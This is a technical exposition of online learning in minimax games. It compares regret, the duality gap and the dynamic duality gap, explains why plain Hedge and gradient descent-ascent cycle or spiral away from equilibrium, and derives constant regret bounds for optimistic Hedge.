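# Coordinating two learners in online minimax games when the game is stable or predictable

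## The repeated game and how the two players are scored

Online learning studies algorithms that repeatedly make a decision and then observe its loss, with no assumption about how the losses are generated. In a minimax game, the x-player picks $x$ to make a number $f(x, y)$ small, while the y-player picks $y$ to make it large. In an online minimax game, the two players play repeatedly, each adjusting to what happened in earlier rounds. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about minimax games in 1928. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, connected it to online learning by showing that a player who only learns from past rounds does, on average, almost as well as the theorem guarantees. Later work lets the payoffs change over time, as they do in dynamic pricing and advertising auctions, which Meng and Liu (2023) give as examples in *Online Saddle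 Point Problem and Online Convex-Concave Optimization*.

Most of this theory gives each player a separate algorithm. This is safe, because each algorithm's guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, but it may be wasteful. If the game never changes, or changes predictably, much of what surprises each player is just the other player's learning, and coordinating the two players might avoid that surprise. How much coordination can help depends largely on how performance is measured.

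### The protocol

In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, the x-player chooses $x_t$ from a set $X$ and the y-player chooses $y_t$ from a set $Y$, neither knowing the payoff function $f_t$. The environment then reveals $f_t$. Both sets are compact and convex (closed, bounded, and containing every mixture of their points). The function $f_t$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, so for either player a mixture of two strategies does at least as well as the average of their separate results. In a fixed game, $f_t$ is the same function $f$ every round, while in a changing game it may differ between rounds. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) allows an adversary who knows both algorithms and all earlier choices to pick the payoffs.

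Matrix games are the main case. The x-player has $m$ actions, the y-player has $n$, and a matrix $A_t$ lists the amount the x-player loses to the y-player for each pair of actions. A strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and the expected payoff is $f_t(x, y) = x^\top A_t y$.

In matching pennies each player shows one face of a coin. The x-player wins a penny if the faces match and loses one if they differ. Write $a$ for the x-player's lean towards heads, running from $-1$ (always tails) through $0$ (a fair coin) to $1$ (always heads), and $b$ for the y-player's. The expected payoff is then simply

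$$f(a, b) = -ab.$$

A saddle point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$f(x^*, v) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(u, y^*) \quad \text{for all } u \in X,\ v \in Y.$$

In a zero-sum game this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, and every $f_t$ that meets the conditions above has at least one. In matching pennies it is $a = b = 0$, where both players toss fair coins and the payoff is 0.

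### Regret and the duality gap

The oldest score looks at one player at a time. Regret is a player's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t, y_t) - \min_{u \in X} \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u, y_t), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}^y_T = \max_{v \in Y} \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t, v) - \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Regret is calculated with the opponent's play held fixed, even though a learning opponent would probably have replied differently to a different strategy.

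To judge the pair in a single round, one might compare the payoff with its value at the saddle point. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on the subject, warns against this, since the difference can vanish far from any saddle point. Suppose the x-player in matching pennies tosses a fair coin and the y-player always shows heads. The payoff is 0, just as at equilibrium, yet the x-player could win every round by always showing heads. (Scores based on equilibrium value, which some authors use for changing games, have to contend with the same defect.) The duality gap avoids it by asking what each player could have gained:

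$$\mathrm{gap}_t = \max_{v \in Y} f_t(x_t, v) - \min_{u \in X} f_t(u, y_t).$$

Adding and subtracting $f_t(x_t, y_t)$ shows that the gap is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response to the other's current action. It is never negative and is zero exactly at a saddle point. In matching pennies it equals $|a_t| + |b_t|$, so the pair in the example, with $a_t = 0$ and $b_t = 1$, has a gap of 1.

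The total gap is the sum of $\mathrm{gap}_t$ over all $T$ rounds. It is more demanding than regret because it uses best responses that can change from round to round, while regret uses one fixed alternative for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues point out that the total gap is an upper bound on each player's regret but can be much larger.

### One score that contains the others

Ordinary online learning has a similar pair of scores, and dynamic regret covers the range between them. It compares a player with any chosen sequence of strategies instead of a single fixed one. Applying it to both players, with comparison sequences $u_1, \dots, u_T$ and $v_1, \dots, v_T$, and adding the results gives

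$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big)}_{\text{x-player's dynamic regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(x_t, y_t)\big)}_{\text{y-player's dynamic regret}} = \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, v_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big).$$

The payoffs the players received cancel. Meng and Liu introduced the right-hand side as the "generalized duality gap", and *A Modular Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Convex-Concave Optimization* (Meng, Lei and Liu, 2025) calls it the dynamic duality gap.

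The meaning of this measure depends on the comparison sequence. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ stay constant at each player's best fixed strategy in hindsight, the measure is the sum of the two players' regrets. If $u_t$ is the best response to $y_t$ in each round and $v_t$ is the best response to $x_t$, it is the total gap. If one player has only one strategy, it reduces to the other player's dynamic regret, so anything impossible for a single learner is also impossible here.

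Meng and Liu also suggest comparing the players with each round's saddle point when the aim is to follow a moving equilibrium. This can be a very lenient test. In matching pennies, $f(x_t, y^*)$ and $f(x^*, y_t)$ are both 0 whatever the players do, so even bad play scores zero. A small dynamic duality gap is therefore informative only if we know which comparison was used, and the total gap is the safest choice for checking whether the pair is at equilibrium.

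### What low regret buys in a fixed game

Regret makes no mention of equilibrium, but in a fixed game it leads to one. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the strategies that the players used over $T$ rounds. Then

$$\max_{v \in Y} f(\bar x, v) - \min_{u \in X} f(u, \bar y) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}^x_T + \mathrm{Reg}^y_T}{T}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Fix any $u$ and $v$. Convexity in $x$ gives $f(\bar x, v) \le \frac1T \sum_t f(x_t, v)$, and concavity in $y$ gives $f(u, \bar y) \ge \frac1T \sum_t f(u, y_t)$. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract the average payoff actually received:

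$$f(\bar x, v) - f(u, \bar y) \le \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f(x_t, v) - f(x_t, y_t)\big) + \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f(x_t, y_t) - f(u, y_t)\big).$$

The first sum is at most $\mathrm{Reg}^y_T$ and the second at most $\mathrm{Reg}^x_T$. Since $u$ and $v$ were arbitrary, the bound also holds for the maximum over all pairs, which is the duality gap of $(\bar x, \bar y)$. Neither player can gain more than this bound by deviating from the averages.

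In their 1996 paper, Freund and Schapire prove the result for one learner against an opponent who always best-responds, and use it to give a short proof of von Neumann's theorem. The journal version is *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) credits the 1999 paper with the first proof for two players who both run multiplicative weights, a rule that shrinks the probability of each action according to how much it would have lost. According to Orabona, game theorists already knew variants of the theorem in the 1950s, though nobody had published one.

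With losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ actions, Freund and Schapire bound the learner's average regret after $T$ rounds by $\sqrt{2 \ln n / T} + (\ln n)/T$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.012, so if both players use the rule, their average strategies have a duality gap of at most about 0.024. Equivalently, a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is the form used in Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

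All of this concerns the average strategies, which the players may never have played. Suppose the players of matching pennies cycle through four rounds: heads against heads, heads against tails, tails against tails, tails against heads. The x-player wins two rounds and loses two. Any fixed strategy would also have broken even against this opponent, so the x-player's regret is zero, and so is the y-player's. The average strategies are fair coins, which form an exact equilibrium. Yet in every round the loser could have won by switching sides, so the duality gap was 2, the largest possible in this game. After $T$ such rounds the sum of regrets is 0 and the total gap is $2T$.

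Real algorithms can behave much like this contrived cycle. Orabona runs gradient steps for both players on $f(x, y) = (x-5)(y-5)$, with $x$ and $y$ between $-10$ and $10$. The average strategies converge to the saddle point at $(5, 5)$, but the strategies themselves never do. The averages are enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees nothing about individual rounds, which matter to players who are affected by the result of each one. The theorem also requires a fixed game. If the saddle point moves halfway through, the average strategies may be close to neither the old saddle point nor the new one.

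### Stable games and predictable games

Two quantities describe how difficult a changing game is. The path length of a comparison sequence is the total distance it moves,

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^T \big(\|u_t - u_{t-1}\| + \|v_t - v_{t-1}\|\big).$$

Path length is zero for constant sequences and can grow in proportion to $T$. It measures changes in the comparison sequence, not in the game. In the four-round cycle, the game never changes, but the best responses that define the total gap keep switching between heads and tails, so their path length grows linearly. A bound that depends on path length can therefore be useless for the total gap even when the game is stable.

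Prediction error looks at the payoffs themselves. A predictor supplies a guess $h_t$ before round $t$, and its error is the largest difference from the truth over all strategy pairs:

$$\rho(f_t, h_t) = \max_{u \in X,\ v \in Y} \big|h_t(u, v) - f_t(u, v)\big|.$$

In a matrix game, this is the largest error in any entry of the matrix. The simplest predictor repeats the last payoff, $h_t = f_{t-1}$. In a fixed game its error is zero from the second round on, and in a slowly drifting game it stays small. But a game can be predictable without being stable. If the players in matching pennies swap roles every round, the last payoff is off by 2 each time, while the payoff from two rounds ago is correct.

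### What the players get to see

Papers in this area make different assumptions about what the players observe, so results that look comparable often aren't. Meng and Liu assume that both players see the whole function $f_t$ after each round, including the payoffs of strategy pairs that neither of them considered. They note that this is more than "full information" usually means in online learning.

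The more common assumption is that each player sees only how each of their strategies would have done against the opponent's actual choice. In a matrix game, the x-player sees the vector $A_t y_t$ and the y-player sees $x_t^\top A_t$, but neither sees $A_t$. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption for changing games, and *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) makes it for fixed ones. This feedback is enough for independent learners, who update only from their own observed payoffs, but players generally can't use it to solve the last round's game, since one vector does not determine a matrix.

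The weakest feedback, called bandit feedback, is a single realised payoff. Each player draws an action, and both learn only the payoff from that pair, perhaps with noise. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies this case with one central learner choosing both strategies and measures the learner's performance by the total gap. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves that, in a fixed game, the strategies that independent learners actually play in round $k$ can come within about $k^{-1/4}$ of equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game.

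### What one can hope for

Against arbitrary payoffs, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable. Suppose the x-player picks heads or tails in every round, winning a penny if the pick matches a fair coin toss and losing a penny otherwise. No algorithm can predict the toss, so its expected total is zero. Always playing the face that came up more often would have won the difference between the two counts, which averages roughly $0.8\sqrt T$, or 80 pennies after 10,000 rounds. Orabona proves the general version of this lower bound for any bounded convex set and shows that gradient steps match it up to a constant, which settles the rate for general convex losses. *Online Min-Max Optimization* (2026) notes that regret falls to order $\log T$ for strongly convex losses, which curve upward at a guaranteed rate.

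A learner compares less well against a sequence that moves than against a fixed one. A sequence that called every toss correctly would have won all $T$ pennies, which no learner can match. For cases between these two extremes, Meng and colleagues show that if the path length may be as large as $P$, some sequence of payoffs forces a dynamic duality gap of order at least $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$.

The coin-toss argument works because the payoffs don't depend on what the players do. In a fixed game, however, the x-player's loss vector is $A y_t$, which changes only when the y-player moves. If both players move slowly, each can predict its losses fairly well, so the $\sqrt T$ barrier does not apply and a bound that does not grow with $T$ may be possible. Orabona achieves this for regret without joint computation, giving a pair of independent learners whose regrets both stay below a constant in a fixed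 game with smooth payoffs.

The total gap is harder to bound. When Zhang and colleagues listed the best results for fixed games in 2022, the bound on regret was constant but the bound on the total gap was of order $\sqrt T$. A year later, Meng and Liu obtained a constant bound on the gap with an algorithm that computes both players' strategies together. Their players also see all of $f_t$, so comparing the two results can't show how much of the improvement comes from coordination and how much from better information.

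## Why plain independent learners do poorly in a fixed game

Even in a fixed game, a player's losses change whenever the opponent's strategy does. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) describes the resulting feedback, in which each player's learning changes the other's losses and therefore what the other learns. A plain update ignores this feedback and responds to the losses just seen, but by the time the response takes effect, the opponent has moved too.

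### Two plain updates

Hedge is another name for the multiplicative weights rule. If $\ell_t(j)$ is the loss of action $j$ in round $t$ and $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate, the next strategy is

$$x_{t+1}(j) = \frac{x_t(j)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(j)}}{\sum_k x_t(k)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(k)}}.$$

The x-player runs Hedge on the losses $\ell_t = A y_t$, and the y-player runs it on the losses $-A^\top x_t$. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that with $n$ actions, the learning rate that gives Hedge its $\sqrt T$ guarantee against arbitrary losses is near $\sqrt{\log n / T}$.

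Gradient descent-ascent works on any convex-concave game with gradients. The x-player steps downhill and the y-player uphill, both from the current pair:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t)\big), \qquad y_{t+1} = \Pi_Y\big(y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t)\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ projects a point outside the strategy set onto the nearest point in the set. Several of the papers below use a variant in which each player keeps a running score, the starting point plus all steps so far, and projects it only to get the strategy for the round. The two versions agree until a player reaches the edge of the set. After that they differ, because the variant's score can keep growing while the strategy stays at the edge.

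### The outward spiral

Take $f(x, y) = xy$ with both strategies between $-1$ and $1$. This is matching pennies with the faces of one coin relabelled, so that the x-player now loses when the faces match. The saddle point is $(0, 0)$. Away from the edges, simultaneous gradient steps give

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring both and adding them, the terms $-2\eta x_t y_t$ and $+2\eta x_t y_t$ cancel, which leaves

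$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

So for any step size $\eta$, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ every round. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is only about half a percent per round, but the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 rounds. The two learners circle the saddle point about once every 63 rounds, ending each circuit about 37% further from it.

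The duality gap is again $|x_t| + |y_t|$, which is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$ times the distance from equilibrium. It can dip within a circuit, but it must grow overall as the spiral widens. Starting from $(0.5, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the gap rises from 0.5 to about 1.13 after 100 steps.

The averages behave much better. Adding up the x-player's steps gives $x_{T+1} = x_1 - \eta \sum_t y_t$, and therefore

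$$\bar y = \frac{x_1 - x_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

The y-player's average strategy is close to 0 whenever the x-player ends up not too far from where it started, and the same holds with the roles reversed. In the run just described, the average strategies over the first 100 rounds have a duality gap of about 0.16, even though the strategies the players are using by then are further from equilibrium than the ones they started with.

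Tuning the step controls regret but barely reduces the total gap, because a smaller step slows the spiral without reversing it. Suppose the players know they will play 10,000 rounds and choose $\eta = 1/\sqrt T = 0.01$, again starting from $(0.5, 0)$. The distance then grows by a factor of about $\sqrt e \approx 1.65$ over the game, so they never reach the edge. The formula for the averages bounds the sum of their regrets by about 190, but the gap is at least 0.5 in every round, so the total gap is at least 5,000.

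### Cycling and divergence in general

If the steps become infinitely small, the factor $1 + \eta^2$ disappears and the spiral becomes a circle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a general version of this for a family of continuous-time learners that includes Hedge and gradient steps. Their result covers zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one that plays every action with positive probability. From almost every starting point, the pair returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. The pair therefore doesn't converge, even though each player's total regret stays below a constant whatever the opponent does.

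The proof relies on a quantity, similar to the squared distance in the example, that stays constant along the path. When learners move in discrete rounds instead, this quantity rises. For Hedge, the calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(x^* \| x) = \sum_j x^*(j) \log \frac{x^*(j)}{x(j)},$$

which is zero when $x = x^*$ and goes to infinity as $x$ abandons an action that $x^*$ uses. Substituting the Hedge update gives

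$$D(x^*\|x_{t+1}) - D(x^*\|x_t) = \eta \langle x^*, \ell_t\rangle + \log \sum_j x_t(j) e^{-\eta \ell_t(j)} \;\ge\; \eta \langle x^* - x_t, \ell_t \rangle,$$

where the inequality comes from the concavity of the logarithm. Now add the same expression for the y-player. The actual payoffs cancel, and the right-hand sides sum to $\eta\,(x^{*\top} A y_t - x_t^\top A y^*)$. At a fully mixed equilibrium, each player's strategy makes the opponent indifferent between all actions, so both terms equal the value of the game and their difference is zero. The combined divergence can therefore never fall. It strictly rises unless the players are already at equilibrium.

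Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, derive this movement away from equilibrium and show that it persists when the players use different or decreasing step sizes, or other rules from the same family. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves that Hedge converges to the boundary. With payoffs between $-1$ and $1$ and any constant rate up to $1/4$, there is, for every $\delta > 0$, a round after which some action, not necessarily the same one each round, always has probability at most $\delta$. If the fully mixed equilibrium is unique and the rate is small enough, Cheung shows that at least two of the probabilities fall almost to zero and then recover above a fixed level infinitely often.

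Making the rule random doesn't solve the problem either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that if the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, then under a random version of the rule, once the strategies leave a closed region inside the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite.

Games without a fully mixed equilibrium are partly an exception. In continuous time, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses, and then cycle among the rest. If the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses only one action, they converge to it because they abandon all the others.

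### Hedge can't beat the worst-case regret

Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, prove that two copies of Hedge don't achieve lower regret against each other in a fixed game than one copy does against an adversary. Their lower bound uses a two-action game that can depend on both the horizon $T$ and the learning rate $\eta$. For any sufficiently large $T$ and any $\eta > 0$, which may itself depend on $T$, there is such a game in which, if both players run Hedge at rate $\eta$ from the strategy $(0.4, 0.6)$, at least one of them has regret of order at least $\sqrt T$ after some number of rounds between $T$ and $T + \sqrt T$.

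The theorem rules out a learning rate, chosen with good knowledge of the game's length, that keeps regret below order $\sqrt T$ in every two-action game throughout that short window. The game may depend on the learning rate, so the theorem doesn't provide one game that causes high regret at every rate. It also doesn't guarantee high regret at round $T$ itself. Chen and Peng add that the uneven starting strategy only simplifies the proof.

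The main case is matching pennies, with a rate between a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt T$ and 3. The argument turns the outward drift into regret:

1. By round $T$, the combined divergence from fair coins is at least of order $\eta \sqrt T$. At least one player, say the x-player, is then extremely close to always playing one face.
2. Hedge changes the odds between two actions by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$ per round. The x-player therefore needs order $\sqrt T$ rounds to come back, and until then keeps playing the same face at least three quarters of the time.
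3. Meanwhile the y-player moves steadily towards the face that wins. Crossing from probability $1/4$ to $3/4$ takes at most $6/\eta$ rounds, which is too short to fill the window. There must be a stretch of order $\sqrt T$ rounds in which both players are lopsided, and one of them loses a constant amount in every round.
4. The x-player's running total changes by order $\sqrt T$ over that stretch, so it must be at least that far from zero at one end. Whoever is behind at that point has regret at least as large as the deficit, because in matching pennies the better fixed face never loses overall.

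The remaining cases use games that are not zero-sum. If the learning rate $\eta$ is below order $1/\sqrt T$, Chen and Peng give the y-player equal losses on both actions, so the y-player never changes strategy. The x-player has a better action but starts with probability 0.4 on it, and takes at least $1/(2\eta)$ rounds to raise that probability to one half. If $\eta$ is 3 or more, Chen and Peng use a game in which both players do better when their actions differ. The players start from the same strategy, so they overshoot together and their regret is of order $T$.

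The gaps this leaves for zero-sum games are easy to fill. For small rates, a zero-sum game whose payoff depends only on the x-player's action produces the same slow start. For a constant rate $\eta$ above 3, matching pennies with smaller stakes works. Hedge depends only on the rate multiplied by the loss, so cutting the stakes to $3/\eta$ of a penny has the same effect as lowering the rate to 3, which the main case covers. The regret is still of order $\sqrt T$, with a smaller constant.

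The theorem concerns one player's regret, and in matching pennies one player's losses are the other's winnings. In a matrix game, the duality gap of the average strategies equals the earlier bound, the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$. A large positive regret and a large negative one could cancel in that sum, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the averages approach equilibrium slowly.

### Gradient steps of constant size

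Standard theory recommends steps that shrink over time, or a step chosen for a known $T$. With a constant step $\eta$, the general guarantee is only that regret is at most of order $\eta T$. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a stronger bound for the running-score version of gradient descent-ascent in two-by-two zero-sum games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. For any constant step, regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$, and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. Unless the players start at equilibrium, the strategies themselves end up on the boundary, so both players randomise at the same time in only finitely many rounds.

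In the proof, the scores spiral outwards. Each circuit adds a constant to their distance from equilibrium and takes time proportional to that distance, so $k$ circuits take on the order of $k^2$ rounds. Each circuit adds at most a constant to regret, so regret is of order $k$, or $\sqrt T$.

Bailey and Piliouras prove that this rate is tight with matching pennies at step 1 and both players starting on heads, a case simple enough to follow by hand. Write heads as 1 and tails as $-1$. A step of 1 on the probabilities moves each player's score by 2 per round on this scale, and the pair of scores runs

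$$(1, 1),\ (-1, 3),\ (-3, 1),\ (-5, -1),\ (-3, -3),\ (-1, -5),\ (1, -7),\ \dots$$

No score ever falls strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so neither player randomises. The x-player loses once, wins twice, loses three times, wins four times, and so on. The runs get longer because a player has to cancel out a larger score before switching faces.

After 99 runs, the players have played 4,950 rounds and the x-player is down 50 pennies. The y-player has shown heads and tails equally often, so the x-player would have broken even with any fixed strategy. The x-player's regret is therefore 50. The y-player has won 50 pennies but could have won 100 by always showing tails, so its regret is also 50. The average strategies are nearly fair coins, and their duality gap is about 0.02. But the strategies played in each round have a gap of 2, as in the four-round cycle, so the total gap is 9,900.

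Larger games are harder to analyse. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient play has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in a family of games that extends rock-paper-scissors to any number of actions, provided both players start from the same strategy and the step is large enough. Large steps make gradient play resemble fictitious play, in which each player always chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole history, and the strategies then move through the actions in a regular order. In simulations, large constant steps even gave lower regret than steps of order $1/\sqrt T$. Whether every constant step achieves $\sqrt T$ regret in these games is still open, as is the corresponding question for Hedge. Cheung's upper bound for Hedge at a constant rate is the general one, which grows in proportion to $T$.

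### Regret, total gap and the last strategy

The common summary of these results, that plain learners "fail to converge" in zero-sum games, combines three claims that are supported by different evidence.

Chen and Peng's theorem supports the claim about regret for Hedge, and the matching pennies example supports it for gradient steps. An adversary can force regret of order $\sqrt T$, but in a fixed game independent learners can achieve much lower regret with a better rule. Soleymani and Piliouras keep every player's regret below a constant by using the previous round's losses as a prediction, and *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* reports that a similar change to Hedge also gives a constant bound. The order of moves also matters. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that if the players take turns and a fully mixed equilibrium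 exists, the duality gap of the averages shrinks like $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ in the example above.

The claim about the last strategy is based on the cycling and divergence results. These results aren't evidence of high regret, because the continuous-time learners cycle forever with constant regret.

When the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed, the total gap for two Hedge players with the same constant rate grows in proportion to $T$ from any start except the equilibrium itself. This holds for every learning rate, including the one that gives the best regret guarantee. The total gap grows this way because the combined divergence never drops below its starting value, so the players stay a minimum distance from equilibrium and the duality gap in every round is at least some positive constant. Failure to converge alone would not guarantee this growth, since the players could leave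 equilibrium again and again, but so briefly and rarely that the total gap stayed small.

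## Optimistic updates that make each player predictable to the other

An optimistic update is a plain update plus a guess of the next round's losses, usually that they will equal the last round's. In a fixed game, this guess is accurate when the opponent changes strategy slowly. The same calculation proves that two optimistic learners slow down against each other and that their regret stays small.

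### Counting the last round twice

Optimistic Hedge is Hedge with the most recent losses counted twice, once as history and once as a prediction:

$$x_{t+1}(j) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s(j) + \ell_t(j)\Big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ stands for rescaling the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing this formula for two neighbouring rounds gives the update in one step,

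$$x_{t+1}(j) \;\propto\; x_t(j)\, e^{-\eta\,(2\ell_t(j) - \ell_{t-1}(j))},$$

starting from the uniform strategy with $\ell_0 = 0$. Plain Hedge has $\ell_t$ in the exponent instead of $2\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. The players observe exactly what they observed before, and each only has to remember one more vector.

The same change reverses the outward spiral of gradient descent-ascent. On $f(x, y) = xy$, away from the edges, the optimistic steps are

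$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

The expression $2y_t - y_{t-1}$ is where the y-player will be next round if it keeps moving at its current speed. Aiming there tilts each step slightly inwards. Treating the pair as the complex number $x_t + i y_t$ turns the two equations into one linear recurrence, and for $\eta < 1/2$ its solution shrinks in the long run by a factor of

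$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2}\big)}$$

per round. With $\eta = 0.1$ this is about 0.995, where the plain update had 1.005. Starting from $(0.5, 0)$, the distance from equilibrium after 100 rounds is about 0.31 instead of 0.82, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 0.003. The total gap stays below 150 however long the game lasts.

### A regret bound with three terms

For Hedge, the general bound follows from one identity. Suppose a strategy $q$ comes from a strategy $p$ by $q(j) \propto p(j) e^{-\eta g(j)}$. Taking logarithms gives, for every strategy $u$,

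$$\eta \langle q - u, g\rangle = D(u\|p) - D(u\|q) - D(q\|p),$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The optimistic update has this form, with $p = x_t$, $q = x_{t+1}$ and $g = 2\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. To use it, split the x-player's regret in round $t$ against $u$ as follows:

$$\langle x_t - u, \ell_t\rangle = \langle x_t - x_{t+1}, \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}\rangle + \langle x_{t+1} - u,\, 2\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}\rangle + \langle x_t - u, \ell_{t-1}\rangle - \langle x_{t+1} - u, \ell_t\rangle.$$

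Now add up the rounds. The last two terms cancel between neighbouring rounds. They leave nothing at the start, because $\ell_0 = 0$, and nothing at the end if the player makes no prediction for round $T+1$, which never takes place. The identity replaces the second term with divergences, and most of these cancel in the same way. The one that survives, $D(u\|x_1)$, is at most $\log m$ because $x_1$ is uniform. This leaves

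$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T \le \frac{\log m}{\eta} + \sum_{t=1}^T \langle x_t - x_{t+1}, \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}\rangle - \frac1\eta \sum_{t=1}^T D(x_{t+1}\|x_t).$$

Two standard inequalities finish the job. The divergence $D(q\|p)$ is at least $\frac12\|q-p\|_1^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The inner product is at most $\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|_1$ times the largest entry of $\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$, and a product $ab$ is at most $\frac{\eta}{2c}a^2 + \frac{c}{2\eta}b^2$ for any $c > 0$. The result is

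$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T \;\le\; \frac{\log m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2c}\,E_T - \frac{1-c}{2\eta}\,S_T.$$

Here $E_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}\|_\infty^2$ sums the squared changes in the player's losses, and $S_T = \sum_{t=2}^T \|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_1^2$ sums the squared changes in its strategy. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) starts from this version.

The constant $\log m / \eta$ is the part of the regret bound that comes from starting without knowing which action is good. The middle term grows with every change in the player's losses, since each change is an error in the prediction. The last term lowers the bound as the player's own movement increases, and the free number $c$ sets how much of that reduction is used to offset the prediction errors. Without a prediction, the middle term contains $\|\ell_t\|_\infty^2$ instead, which adds up every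 round even if the losses never change. This is why the standard analysis of plain Hedge gives a $\sqrt T$ bound.

### How the two bounds cancel

Nothing so far depends on who the opponent is. In a fixed matrix game, though, $\ell_t = A y_t$, so the x-player's losses change only when the y-player moves. If the entries of $A$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, no action's loss can change in one round by more than $\|y_t - y_{t-1}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes in the y-player's probabilities.

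The movement that costs the x-player regret is therefore the same movement for which the y-player's bound has a credit. With a shared learning rate $\eta$ and $c = 1/2$ for both players, the two bounds add up to

$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T + \mathrm{Reg}^y_T \le \frac{\log m + \log n}{\eta} + 2\eta + \Big(\eta - \frac{1}{4\eta}\Big)\sum_{t=2}^T \Big(\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_1^2 + \|y_t - y_{t-1}\|_1^2\Big).$$

The extra $2\eta$ comes from the first round, when neither player has anything to base a prediction on. For $\eta \le 1/2$ the bracket in front of the sum is zero or negative, so everything that could grow with $T$ drops out. At $\eta = 1/2$ the bound becomes

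$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T + \mathrm{Reg}^y_T \le 2(\log m + \log n) + 1.$$

If the players use different rates $\eta$ and $\eta'$, the condition becomes $\eta\eta' \le 1/4$ under the best choice of the free constants. One player can use a high rate if the other's is low enough, but neither can check the condition without knowing both rates. Both players also need to know the scale of the payoffs, because the limit falls to $1/(4L^2)$ if the entries of $A$ can be as large as $L$.

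In a zero-sum game, if both rates are strictly below the limit, the bound on the sum of the regrets also limits each player's regret, so a large positive regret cannot be offset by a large negative one. The sum equals $T$ times the duality gap of the average strategies, so it cannot be negative. The negative term left over in the bound therefore cannot be larger in size than the constant, and the squared movements of both players add up to a bounded amount over the whole game. Substituting this into the x-player's own bound limits its regret too. With both rates at $1/(2\sqrt3)$, about 0.29, Tsuchiya bounds each player's regret by $3\sqrt3(\log m + \log n) + 1/\sqrt3$, or about 24.5 if both have ten actions. At a rate of $1/2$, which is best for the sum, no negative term is left over, so this argument does not bound either player's regret separately.

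### How good the bound is

With ten actions each, the bound on the sum of the players' regrets is about 10.2 for every $T$. Hedge's guarantee against arbitrary losses, $\sqrt{T \log m}$, is about 1,517 per player after a million rounds. Chen and Peng's lower bound means that no tuning of plain Hedge gets below order $\sqrt T$, even in fixed games. The optimistic players' average strategies reach a duality gap of 0.01 after about 1,000 rounds, while two players with regrets of $\sqrt{T \log m}$ each would need about 92,000 rounds.

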